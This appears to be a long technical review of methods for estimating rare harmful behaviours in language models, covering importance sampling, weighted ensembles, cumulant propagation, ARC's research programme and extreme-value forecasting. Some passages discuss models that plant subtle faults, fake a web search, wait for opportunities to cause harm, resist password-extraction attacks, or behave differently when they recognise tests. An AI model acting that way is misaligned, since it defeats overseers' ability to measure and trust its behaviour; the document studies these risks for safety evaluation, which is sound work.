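About a million ordinary completions were enough to estimate a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ to within 0.7%. Counting how often the event occurred would have taken nearly five trillion completions to reach the same precision. This shortcut relies on understanding the event, and it is unavailable for something like "the model deletes important data", because no single step determines whether that happens.

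The method under test, iterative unalignment, repeatedly adjusts a copy of the model. Each adjustment raises a smooth score related to the event, while a penalty limits how far the copy departs from the original. The copy then serves as the proposal distribution, with exact importance weights. Unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, iterative unalignment doesn't need examples of the event to start.

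Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion. They usually required 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. For an event of probability p, ordinary sampling needs about 3/p draws to meet this standard, which gives a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. For events in 50-token GPT-2 completions with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, ordinary sampling would need 92 million draws on average, while the adjusted copies needed about 1,100. Including the work of adjusting the copies, the method took about 950 times less computation than ordinary sampling.

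The adjustment takes a lot of computation, so the method is more efficient than ordinary sampling only for events that are rare enough. The next table gives results for three words appearing in a set order within ten tokens, not necessarily side by side. The last column shows the total computation used by ordinary sampling divided by that used by the new method.

| Words in order | True probability | Ordinary draws | Weighted draws | Cost ratio |
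|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| the, was, people | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
| a, the, king | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| the, was, village | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| the, was, connect | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

For the most common event, the method takes about 60 times as much computation as ordinary sampling. It also needs more draws when the event can happen in more ways. Allowing "the", "was" and "connect" to come in any order makes the event three times as likely, but raises the number of draws needed from 1,152 to 4,096.

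Uneven coverage seems to cause most of the error. With 128 draws per estimate, 95% of the estimates for GPT-2's rarest single-token events fell within a factor of about 15 of the truth. If the adjusted copy had made every route to the event more likely by the same factor, the standard error would have been only about 14%, assuming the copy produced the event in 30% of its draws, a typical rate in the examples that Yang and colleagues list.

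Yang and colleagues also ran the tilted path sampler of Dorman and colleagues on five single-token events, with 128,000 completions for each. It estimated 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ for an event whose true probability was 6.2 × 10⁻⁴, and 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ for one whose true probability was 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. It never produced the three rarer tokens, whose probabilities ranged from 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, so its estimates for them were zero. Yang and colleagues warn that runs can miss an event and still pass the usual convergence checks.

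This test may be somewhat unfair to the path sampler, because a competing method's developers ran it with one set of tilts for all five tokens. Those tilts were probably too weak, since they made the most common token less than twice as frequent. Stronger tilts might have let the sampler reach further into the tail, or might have made it get stuck, as they did on the children's stories. The test is still a reason for caution about the deepest tails in the TinyStories results, for which nobody has independent reference values.

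### Moving effort between unfinished responses

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered and change only where the computing effort goes. Their method, which comes from simulations of proteins meeting in solution, is a relative of splitting:

1. Start a fixed number of responses, all with equal weight.
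2. Let the original model extend each one by a few tokens.
3. Sort the unfinished responses into groups according to how likely they seem to lead to the event.
4. Copy or drop responses at random until each group has about the same number, and share the group's total weight equally among them.
5. Repeat until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of those in which the event occurred.

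Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished responses look harmless and two look promising. The two groups hold 98% and 2% of the weight. After step 4, each group has 50 responses, and each response has a weight of 0.0196 in the harmless group or 0.0004 in the promising one. A harmful response from the promising group now adds 0.0004 to the estimate instead of 0.01, but the model has 25 times as many chances to write one.

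Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the groups are formed, though a bad grouping makes it erratic. In their main test, the larger model TinyStories-33M continued a story about a girl and a cabinet, and the event was a high score from a toxicity classifier. The true probability was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, and each run used 14,336 responses. With random groups, the method found no high-scoring responses in 91% of runs, compared with about 84% expected from ordinary sampling.

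Grouping responses by toxicity score found the event in most runs, but the estimates varied more than those from ordinary sampling. Early in a story, the score is a weak predictor of where the text is heading. The researchers got better results by grouping responses by similar activations first and by toxicity score later. The best such grouping found the event in about 97% of runs and needed roughly half as many responses as ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. An automatic clustering program formed the activation groups, so nobody had to interpret the activations.

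A twofold gain is small, and the evidence for it is weak. Over 40 runs, the average estimate from several groupings was within 5% of the reference value, but both figures are much less certain than that. The reference value comes from only about 13 toxic stories in a million drawn by ordinary sampling, so its standard error is 28%, and the average of the 40 runs is uncertain by about 25%. We also can't tell from these runs which method is better. As Liu and colleagues implemented it, the method of Angell and colleagues varied more between runs than ordinary sampling would have, whereas in its original tests it gave a 10- to 20-fold saving.

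Liu and colleagues also sent harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The three events they highlight for Llama have true rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, and their runs used 1,024 responses. Judging by the spread across five runs, the method did no better than ordinary sampling on the two more common events but had less than half the error of ordinary sampling on the rarest. These rates are too high to test a rare-event method properly.

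### When a whole kind of response is missing

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues is close to a direct test for missed responses. They set up each method to estimate how often TinyStories-33M writes strongly toxic stories about the rhinoceros, which happens with probability 4.4 × 10⁻⁵. They then lowered the toxicity threshold to include milder stories, which raised the true probability to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and recalculated the estimates from the same draws.

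The altered model's estimate for the original event was within about 3% of the reference. For the wider event, its draws gave an estimate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, 58% too low, because it produced mostly strongly toxic stories and too few of the milder ones. Estimates from the weighted ensemble draws, which all came from the original model, were off by between 1% and 14%. The researchers could detect the shortfall because they had widened the event themselves and had ordinary draws for comparison. An analyst who had missed the milder stories from the start would have had only the low estimate.

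Nothing in the weights would have indicated the problem, as in the earlier example of a system with two failure regions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same limit, because they cannot tell from the observed weights whether the copy covers unseen routes to the event.

Ordinary draws can reveal a missing kind of response if it is common enough. Angell and colleagues took 10,000 draws for each request, which gave them a 95% chance of seeing any given kind with a probability of at least 3 × 10⁻⁴. Their comparison would probably have exposed an omission of that size, but not one at 10⁻⁶. Yang and colleagues used known probabilities, which expose omissions down to 10⁻⁹ because a missed route makes the estimate too low. However, when the event is the appearance of a named token, the researchers already know what every route has in common, and they built their score from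 it.

Weighted ensemble sampling has some protection because it never makes any response less likely on average. Most runs will still miss a rare kind of response unless the groups happen to favour it. If they don't, a typical run would give too low an estimate, and a very occasional run would give one that is far too high.

None of these researchers had to explain why a model writes the rare response, so the exact correction carries over from physics. But they had to guess what such responses look like or what leads to them. Angell and colleagues in effect assume that the harmful answers a safe model rarely gives resemble those a less safe version often gives. This is plausible for requests the model normally refuses, but less so for a coding assistant that occasionally plants a subtle fault, because planting faults has nothing to do with refusal. An analyst could add a second altered model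 that plants faults freely and sample from both, but would first have to think of that kind of failure.

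## Can a few statistics summarise a network's activations?

Sampling methods can only count the kinds of rare output they produce. An analyst could avoid this limit by summarising the distribution of a network's activations with a few statistics and calculating the tail from those. This should work if the many units in a layer depend on one another only weakly, as they do in wide networks with random weights, because their details then average out. Training can create dependence that a short summary misses, and nobody yet has a general way of finding it.

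### Passing cumulants through a random network

Wu and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons, in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to each result. Every layer has the same width, n units. The weights are independent normal draws with variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent standard normal variables. The task is to calculate the average output of one such network over all inputs, given its weights.

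Their method, cumulant propagation, describes each layer's activations by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a Gaussian distribution, for which they are all zero. The analyst chooses a maximum order K. With K = 2, the method works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance.
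2. Multiply by the weight matrix W. If the incoming numbers have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, the results have means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Treat each result as Gaussian, and calculate the mean and variance of the unit's output. Suppose the unit turns negative numbers into zero and passes on positive ones unchanged. If its incoming number has mean m and standard deviation s, the mean output is mΦ(m/s) + s·d(m/s), where d is the standard normal density.
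4. Multiply the covariance between each pair of different units by the average slope of both units' functions.
5. Repeat for the next layer. The means at the last layer are the estimate.

No input passes through the network. The Gaussian approximation is good because each unit adds up n weakly dependent numbers with random weights. The covariance between two units is typically about 1/√n, and cumulants linking more units are smaller. The error in the estimated mean is about 1/√n if the analyst ignores covariances, and about 1/n if the analyst tracks them but drops everything of higher order. The mean squared errors are therefore about 1/n and 1/n², and in general about 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues proved this scaling for networks of fixed depth with polynomial unit functions, and their experiments agreed with it for the units in step 3.

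Tracking covariances takes about n³ operations per layer, because it multiplies n-by-n matrices. Sampling would need about n² inputs to reach the same squared error of 1/n², and each input takes about n² operations per layer, making about n⁴ per layer in total. Wu and colleagues found a compact way to store the higher cumulants that still needs at least n times fewer operations than sampling, provided the target error is small enough. Measured in arithmetic operations, their best versions at width 256 beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. But the programs often took longer than sampling on real hardware, because the researchers had done little to optimise them.

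### The terms that do not average out

The method needs special treatment for the terms that involve the same unit more than once. Suppose two units receive standard normal numbers with covariance c. After step 3, the covariance of their outputs is

c/4 + c²/(4π) + smaller terms

For two different units at width 256, c is about 1/16, so the second term adds only 2% to the first and the analyst can drop it. But when a unit is paired with itself, c is 1 and the covariance is the unit's variance. The first term alone then gives a variance of 0.25, while the true value is about 0.34. This estimate is 27% too low at any width.

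Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances and the matching higher-order terms directly. For odd K, they also track one extra number that summarises the repeated terms of the next order. A few statistics are enough here only because the researchers worked out which ones mattered. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling as the network got wider, and the method no longer kept up with sampling.

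Depth is a further difficulty because the approximations in each layer feed into the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that with L hidden layers the squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, so at K = 3 doubling the depth would multiply it by eight. Sampling error does not grow with depth. With eight hidden layers of width 256, the fourth-order version was already less accurate than sampling. In narrow networks, adding higher cumulants could make the estimate worse.

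### Rare events in random networks

To test the method on small probabilities, Wu and colleagues changed the last set of units so that each outputs 1 if its incoming number exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding 3. They used 205 random networks of width 256 and tracked cumulants up to the third order, which took about as much arithmetic as running 5,695 sampled inputs.

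With that many inputs, sampling can barely detect a probability of 1/5,695, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. For probabilities 100 times smaller, cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30%. Sampling would need about six million inputs to be as accurate. Cumulant propagation still beat all the alternatives tested at probabilities around 2 × 10⁻⁸, almost 10,000 times smaller than sampling could detect.

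In the earlier example of 1,000 independent parts, adding the skewness to a normal approximation made the tail estimate worse because the number of failures was quite lopsided. In a wide random network, the departures from a Gaussian are much smaller, so a third-order correction remains useful further into the tail. The correction still gets less accurate as the event gets rarer.

### A benchmark with trained language models

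Results for random networks may not carry over to language models. Wu and Hilton tested several estimators on trained models with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random input, including strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and English words, and drew every token independently. For each kind they chose up to 256 target tokens whose reference probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would probably not produce a given target token even once.

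One of their methods, quadratic logit decomposition, assumes that two parts of the activations are independent:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record the 512 activations from which it computes its final scores for each token.
2. "Whiten" these activations, which means transforming them so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would make the target token the model's top choice. If the whitened activations were Gaussian, this would be the engineer's design point.
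4. Split each recorded vector into a part along that direction and a remainder.
5. Combine every part with every remainder, and report the share of combinations in which the target token wins.

Pairing the first component of each recording with the second component of every recording turns 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion combinations, and sorting avoids checking them one by one. If both components contribute equally to the event, the method needs about 1/√p recordings instead of 1/p. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, that is about 32,000 instead of a billion. If only one component matters, the method still needs about 1/p.

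Wu and Hilton also tried two ways of searching for inputs, both using importance weights. Token reweighting uses the model's gradients to find tokens that make the target more likely, then samples those tokens more often, treating each position separately. The input walk changes one token at a time and takes the whole input into account, so it can find tokens that lead to the target only in combination.

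Their average squared errors in log probability correspond to these typical errors, given as factors:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Gaussian fitted to the target's margin | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Token reweighting | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Input walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Searching for inputs was therefore more accurate on average than extrapolating from activations, and the input walk did best on the largest model. A typical error of a factor of five is still large, given that using the same estimate for every token is wrong by a factor of only 14. Quadratic logit decomposition improved with more recordings but levelled off at a lower accuracy than the search methods. Wu and Hilton conclude that its independence assumption is wrong, because more recordings would have removed an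 error caused by too little data.

All of these scores make the methods look better than they would in a real audit. Before scoring each method, Wu and Hilton adjusted its estimates with a curve fitted to the reference probabilities of other tokens, which replaced estimates of zero with a small positive number. Somebody auditing a real model could not make this adjustment because they would not have reference probabilities to fit the curve to.

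### Splitting on activations

Parulekar and Liu scored the same methods without this adjustment, so the search methods' many estimates of zero for the rarest tokens remained. With this scoring, quadratic logit decomposition did better on average than both search methods. Parulekar and Liu had also corrected a programming error in that method, which accounts for some of its improvement.

The estimates were mostly too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Whitening removes correlation, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, so assuming independence can make an estimate too high or too low. The overestimates suggest that the required components occurred together less often than they would if they were independent.

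Parulekar and Liu's method runs splitting on a probability density fitted to the activations. It scores each activation vector by how far the target token's logit is above the highest other logit. The program starts with 2,000 vectors, keeps roughly the top 40% at each level, and moves copies of them in small random steps guided by the slope of the fitted density. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels. The program only repeats the model's last step, from activations to logits, but it does this so often that one estimate for the two-layer model took about 400 seconds, compared with just over one second for quadratic logit decomposition.

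The answer depends on the density fitted to the activations. Parulekar and Liu used a Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, for each whitened activation. With their standard setting, the chance of a value above 6 is about 9 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁹ for a standard normal variable. They varied how heavy the tails were and counted the tokens for which the final estimate was at least 1,000 times too low. For hexadecimal inputs to the two-layer model, these were none of the 12 tokens tested with the heaviest tails, one with the standard setting, six with lighter tails and 11 with a Gaussian. The choice of tails made little difference for two other kinds of input.

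Heavy tails clearly helped with the hardest inputs, but this does not prove that the real activations follow a Student-t distribution. There are only finitely many inputs of a given length, so real activations cannot be arbitrarily large. The fitted density also treats the whitened activations as independent. Giving them a shared tail, so that they tend to be extreme together, removed the one remaining severe underestimate at the standard setting, which is encouraging but involves only one token.

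A few of the 512 untransformed activations have variances orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so the activations also do not look like many similar small contributions. Whitening evens out the variances but does not make the activations independent. Splitting may also find extreme activations that no real text would produce.

Repeating the calculation does not reveal these problems. Parulekar and Liu ran it five times for each of 264 targets, and repeated estimates typically differed by a factor of about 1.3 or less. The errors varied far more from token to token, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and the kind of input. Runs whose estimates were much too low also passed the usual checks on the random steps.

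### How the choice of loss changes the ranking

The two activation methods make different kinds of mistake, so their ranking depends on what an error costs. Wu and Hilton's main loss, for a true probability p and an estimate q, was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

If the estimate is 1,000 times too high, this loss is about 6. If it is 1,000 times too low, the loss is about 992, so a few severe underestimates can dominate the average. Parulekar and Liu compared a loss very close to this one with another that treats overestimates and underestimates almost equally. Both remain finite when the estimate is zero. The average losses were:

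| Model | Decomposition, equal penalties | Splitting, equal penalties | Decomposition, underestimates cost more | Splitting, underestimates cost more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| Two layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Four layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

When underestimates and overestimates were penalised equally, splitting had a lower loss than quadratic logit decomposition for the one- and four-layer models and nearly the same loss for the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition had a much lower loss. Some of splitting's advantage under equal penalties depends on the rarest tokens, whose reference probabilities are uncertain. When Parulekar and Liu excluded the tokens with the least certain probabilities, splitting no longer had the lower loss in every model.

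An estimator that overestimates the smallest probabilities most gives poor evidence that a model is safe enough to use, though someone looking for possible catastrophes might reasonably prefer estimates that are too high. Neither method has a proven upper bound.

### A bit computed twice

Quadratic logit decomposition and splitting describe only the last layer's activations, which they get by running the model. Avoiding sampling requires carrying a description of the activations through all the layers, as cumulant propagation does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives an example in which this goes wrong even though each layer's description looks reasonable.

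Let h(x) be a function that equals 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, with no simple relation to x. The first layer calculates y = h(x) and passes on both x and y. The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the result matches y, which it always does. But a simple description of the first layer includes only that y is 1 half the time, because it cannot express how y depends on x. An analyst using this description therefore treats the two copies of h(x) as independent coin tosses and estimates that the output is 1 with probability 0.5. If the output required 30 different pairs of this kind to match, the same reasoning would give a probability of about 10⁻⁹ for something that happens on every input.

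Tracking more cumulants might not help. Suppose y is 1 when an odd number of 20 random input bits are 1. Any 20 of these 21 bits are independent, so every cumulant that links 20 or fewer of them is zero. Their dependence appears only in the cumulant that links all 21. A layer of 256 units has about 3 × 10³⁰ sets of 21 units, far too many to track, but an analyst who knew which set mattered would need only one more cumulant.

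Such repetition is very unlikely when weights are drawn independently at random, but a trained network may well calculate something useful in one layer and use or recalculate it in another. ARC's remedy is to recognise that both layers calculate h(x) and treat it as one coin toss, which means describing all the layers together.

ARC points out that a network could check whether its own activations are consistent with one another. Real activations always pass, but an approximate description that allows impossible combinations would give the check some chance of failing. If the analyst allows only combinations that some input can produce, the estimate can be positive only if the description includes a real trigger, and finding one may be infeasible. ARC suggests working with general properties such as means and covariances, even if no real distribution has exactly those values.

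An analyst also can't safely choose statistics by how well they describe ordinary activations. ARC considered representing each layer as a sum of independent features, fitted to match the overall distribution. A feature that tracks how lethal a suggested action would be could determine the chance of a catastrophe, but the fit might leave it out because it adds almost nothing to a description of typical inputs. ARC wants a measure of fit that gives such features more weight, but has not found a precise definition.

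### Structured and random weights

Training can also amplify weak dependence between activations. Suppose 256 activations each have mean 0 and variance 1, and a common cause gives every pair a correlation of either 1/16 or −1/16. A unit in the next layer adds them up with weights of 1/16 or −1/16. If the signs of the weights are random, the effects of the correlations mostly cancel, and the total has a variance of about 1. If training has matched the signs to the common cause, every pair adds to the variance, which rises to about 17. If the total is roughly Gaussian, this raises its probability of exceeding 4 from 0.003% to about 17%.

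Covariance propagation would handle this example correctly because it tracks the covariance of every pair of units. It could miss a similar alignment among three or more units. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives this as the main obstacle to extending the method, since training can make particular higher-order departures from a Gaussian much more important.

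Wu and colleagues propose treating trained weights as the combination of a structured part, which training selected, and a random part. In the example above, the structured part is the match between the signs and the common cause. ARC hopes to give an estimator "advice" about such structure and treat everything else as random. The advice might describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical draw.

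ARC does not think the idea works in quite this form. A network might begin by applying a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, to its own weights. The useful structure could then be in the result, and a short description of the weights might not reveal it.

### The matching sampling principle

According to Hilton, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved from language models to simpler random networks after its early experiments. The matching sampling principle now guides this work. It is ARC's conjecture that an estimator given a suitable explanation can do at least as well as random sampling. ARC illustrates the reasoning with a circuit that outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs, although a simple argument gives 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 inputs to detect the difference.

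ARC argues that a difference too large to be chance must have a reason. The circuit might use the same inputs in several places, creating correlations that an explanation could describe. Or perhaps only ten of its input bits matter, and it happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation would then list the ten bits, and the estimator would check the combinations itself.

An explanation is not much use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the conjecture, in which an algorithm builds the explanation alongside training and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If it took exactly as long as training, it would double the computation needed to produce a network.

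Examining only a network's finished weights may miss structure that could be learned by watching its training. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme, notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If somebody scrambled a network this way, no feasible analysis of the weights alone could recover its structure, but an observer who had followed the training might still know it.

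The principle is hard to test. If an estimator does worse than sampling, ARC can always conclude that its explanation was incomplete. ARC also has no formal definition of the deductive, or "mechanistic", reasoning that the estimator must use. Specific algorithms are easier to judge, and the ones for random networks have passed demanding tests.

Results for trained networks are much more limited. In 2025, ARC listed trained two-layer perceptrons among the cases where it had made progress. In 2026, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates become less reliable as the weights stop being random. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem that involves finding structure and giving it to an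 estimator. It says that good small examples would be a major advance, and that continued failure to find any would be a serious warning sign.

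## Do the inputs stay known and indifferent?

Every probability in the earlier sections depended on an input distribution, the stated probability law from which a system's inputs are drawn. In a simulated liquid, this law comes from physics. Each component of an atom's velocity follows a normal distribution whose variance depends only on the temperature and the atom's mass. Bridge designers have no such formula for wind, but they have decades of records. Measuring the wind doesn't change it, although a changing climate can make those records out of date.

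By contrast, people write most of the inputs to a deployed language model. What they write changes with the news, the product and the model's own answers, and some of them are trying to make the model fail.

### Substitutes for a known input law

An analyst can invent an input distribution and state it exactly. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to run subset simulation on language models. They draw a short list of normally distributed random numbers and use a fixed transformation to turn it into one point for each position in the prompt. They replace each point with the nearest token in a second model's embedding space. Small changes to the random numbers tend to change only some of the tokens, so the search can move through prompts gradually.

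Eshra and colleagues scored responses on length and repetition, because long, repetitive responses waste computation. They tested ten models with downloadable weights and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 responses for an estimate. The probabilities varied substantially with the choice of vocabulary map. The method does not ensure that the tokens form a sentence, and they present the results as a way to compare models, not as forecasts of what users will see.

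A log of past conversations is the closest thing to a wind record. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. They used an automated grader to measure how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred, then compared these rates with the rates after release.

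The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The worst forecast was for a behaviour in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2.

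Changes in what users wrote seem to have caused little of this error. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. They calculate that without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even forecasts based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of only 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private ones. For misbehaviour that is common enough to be counted, past conversations are a fairly good substitute for a known distribution of inputs.

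Replays of old conversations are less useful for estimating rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling to address this, but note that it would not help if a new capability leads people to use the model in ways that old conversations don't contain.

The logs also depend partly on the model being tested. A user's third message responds to the model's second answer, so replacing the model changes later inputs, whereas replacing a bridge doesn't change the wind. Williams and colleagues replay only one response at a time. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

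### Correlations that the weights do not contain

A method that reads a network's weights might seem to avoid the need for so much data. It could multiply the frequencies of the separate conditions for a failure, as in ARC's example of a catastrophe that needs three independent conditions. A former ARC researcher has raised an objection to this plan, which we can set out as follows:

1. Some failures happen only when several rare properties of an input coincide.
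2. How often they coincide depends on the people who write the inputs, and the network's weights need not contain this information.
3. A sample of affordable size contains too few cases to measure it.
4. The analyst therefore has to assume something about how the properties are related, and the estimate can be very wrong if the assumption is false.

Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears twice in 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, they occur together with probability (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. Over a billion prompts, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.008 if the properties are independent, 200,000 if they always occur together, and zero if they exclude one another.

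The sample narrows this range only slightly. If the six sightings come from six different prompts, the properties don't always occur together. But a tenth of the prompts with any one property might still have all three, for instance because angry users tend to write that way. The true probability would then be 2 × 10⁻⁵, still 2.5 million times the estimate that assumes independence, and a sample of 10,000 would contain no prompt with all three about 82% of the time.

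The second premise is the most open to challenge, because a language model learns a great deal about how people write. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replies that an estimate only has to use what the model itself has learned. If the weights represent a link between unkindness and untruth, a good explanation of the network should include it, but the analyst needn't find links that the model hasn't learned. ARC aims to understand the inputs "as well as the AI system" does, so that if a model predicts an opportunity to cause harm, the estimate takes that prediction into account.

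The former researcher thinks this standard is unclear, because "what the model knows" could mean two things. It could mean probabilities that training has built into the weights without the model reasoning about them, but nobody has explained precisely which features of the weights would count. It could also mean a probability that the model works out while planning, such as the chance that a signal it is waiting for will appear. This second meaning is clearer, but it requires extracting a belief that the model may conceal. The relevant information is in the few cases where the model makes its plan, so following a whole distribution of inputs through the network may not help.

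ARC's reply seems reasonable for deliberate harm, since a model that waits for an opportunity probably represents how likely one is. It doesn't help with accidents. A model that turns hostile after certain prompts need not represent how often people write them, so an analyst could have all the information in the model and still have no idea of the failure rate. If the model can also search the web, the rate depends on pages that neither the model nor the analyst has seen.

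### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from the queries used to test a language model, much as a hydrologist extrapolates from past floods. It uses extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples.

They extrapolate each query's elicitation probability, meaning the chance that one randomly sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is a graded measure even if every response in the test was harmless. If p is the elicitation probability, the score is

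ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. The fitted law is a straight line for high scores,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to find the score that one query in n exceeds.

For example, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The quantity −ln p has halved, and the fitted law implies that it halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is then 10⁻² for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 0.1 for the riskiest in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries would probably produce no bad responses, but the riskiest query in a larger deployment would produce them fairly often.

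To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much worse. For a normal curve fitted to all the scores, the average error corresponds to a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line forecasts.

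Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes only one run of the model to compute. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole responses and looked for a keyword, and the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. The method also worked for choices such as seeking power, though only on multiple-choice questions.

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by randomly splitting a single pool of queries. They warn that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, and that people may start using a model for new purposes as it becomes more capable.

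A later test on real prompts, in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), had worse results. It used messages marked as toxic from WildChat, the public collection of conversations that Williams and colleagues also used. The score came from the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, the forecast of the highest probability was too low. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

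Schwarzer and Niekum give two main reasons for such underestimates. The tail may curve away from a straight line, or deployment may contain a rare kind of input that the test missed. They built an example of the second problem, in which a model has to keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts are specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts will usually contain at least one. The ordinary prompts carry little information about how the model responds to attacks, so no method can extrapolate from them reliably. This is the same problem as the missed failure region, although the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution.

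If the distributions differ, the error can be larger still. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and deployment prompts from the others, the squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled. They also prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily similar by standard overall measures and still have very different extremes in a large enough deployment. Suppose one real prompt in 100,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, and the test pool contains no such prompts. The two sets of prompts are almost identical overall, but a billion real prompts would include 10,000 from attackers, and about 5,000 would succeed.

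### Systems that respond to testing

A language model can behave differently when it is being tested, because the signs of a test are part of its input, whereas a beam responds to a load in the same way whether or not an engineer has labelled it a test. Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 records of the model's behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

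This shows that a model can recognise tests when asked to, but not that recognising a test changes its behaviour. If it does, the effect on an estimate could be large. Suppose a network misbehaves on one in 1,000 of the inputs it classifies as real, and never on those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 99% of test inputs, testers will measure a failure rate of one in 100,000. If it also mistakes 5% of real inputs for tests, the failure rate on real inputs will be about 95 times higher than the measured rate.

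Importance sampling could in principle correct this mismatch. Inputs that the network treats as real make up 1% of the test and 95% of real use, so each should get a weight of 95. But testers would have to know which inputs the network treats as real, and they usually don't. Replaying real conversations reduces the mismatch itself. In the study by Williams and colleagues, replayed conversations looked like tests about as often as real ones did.

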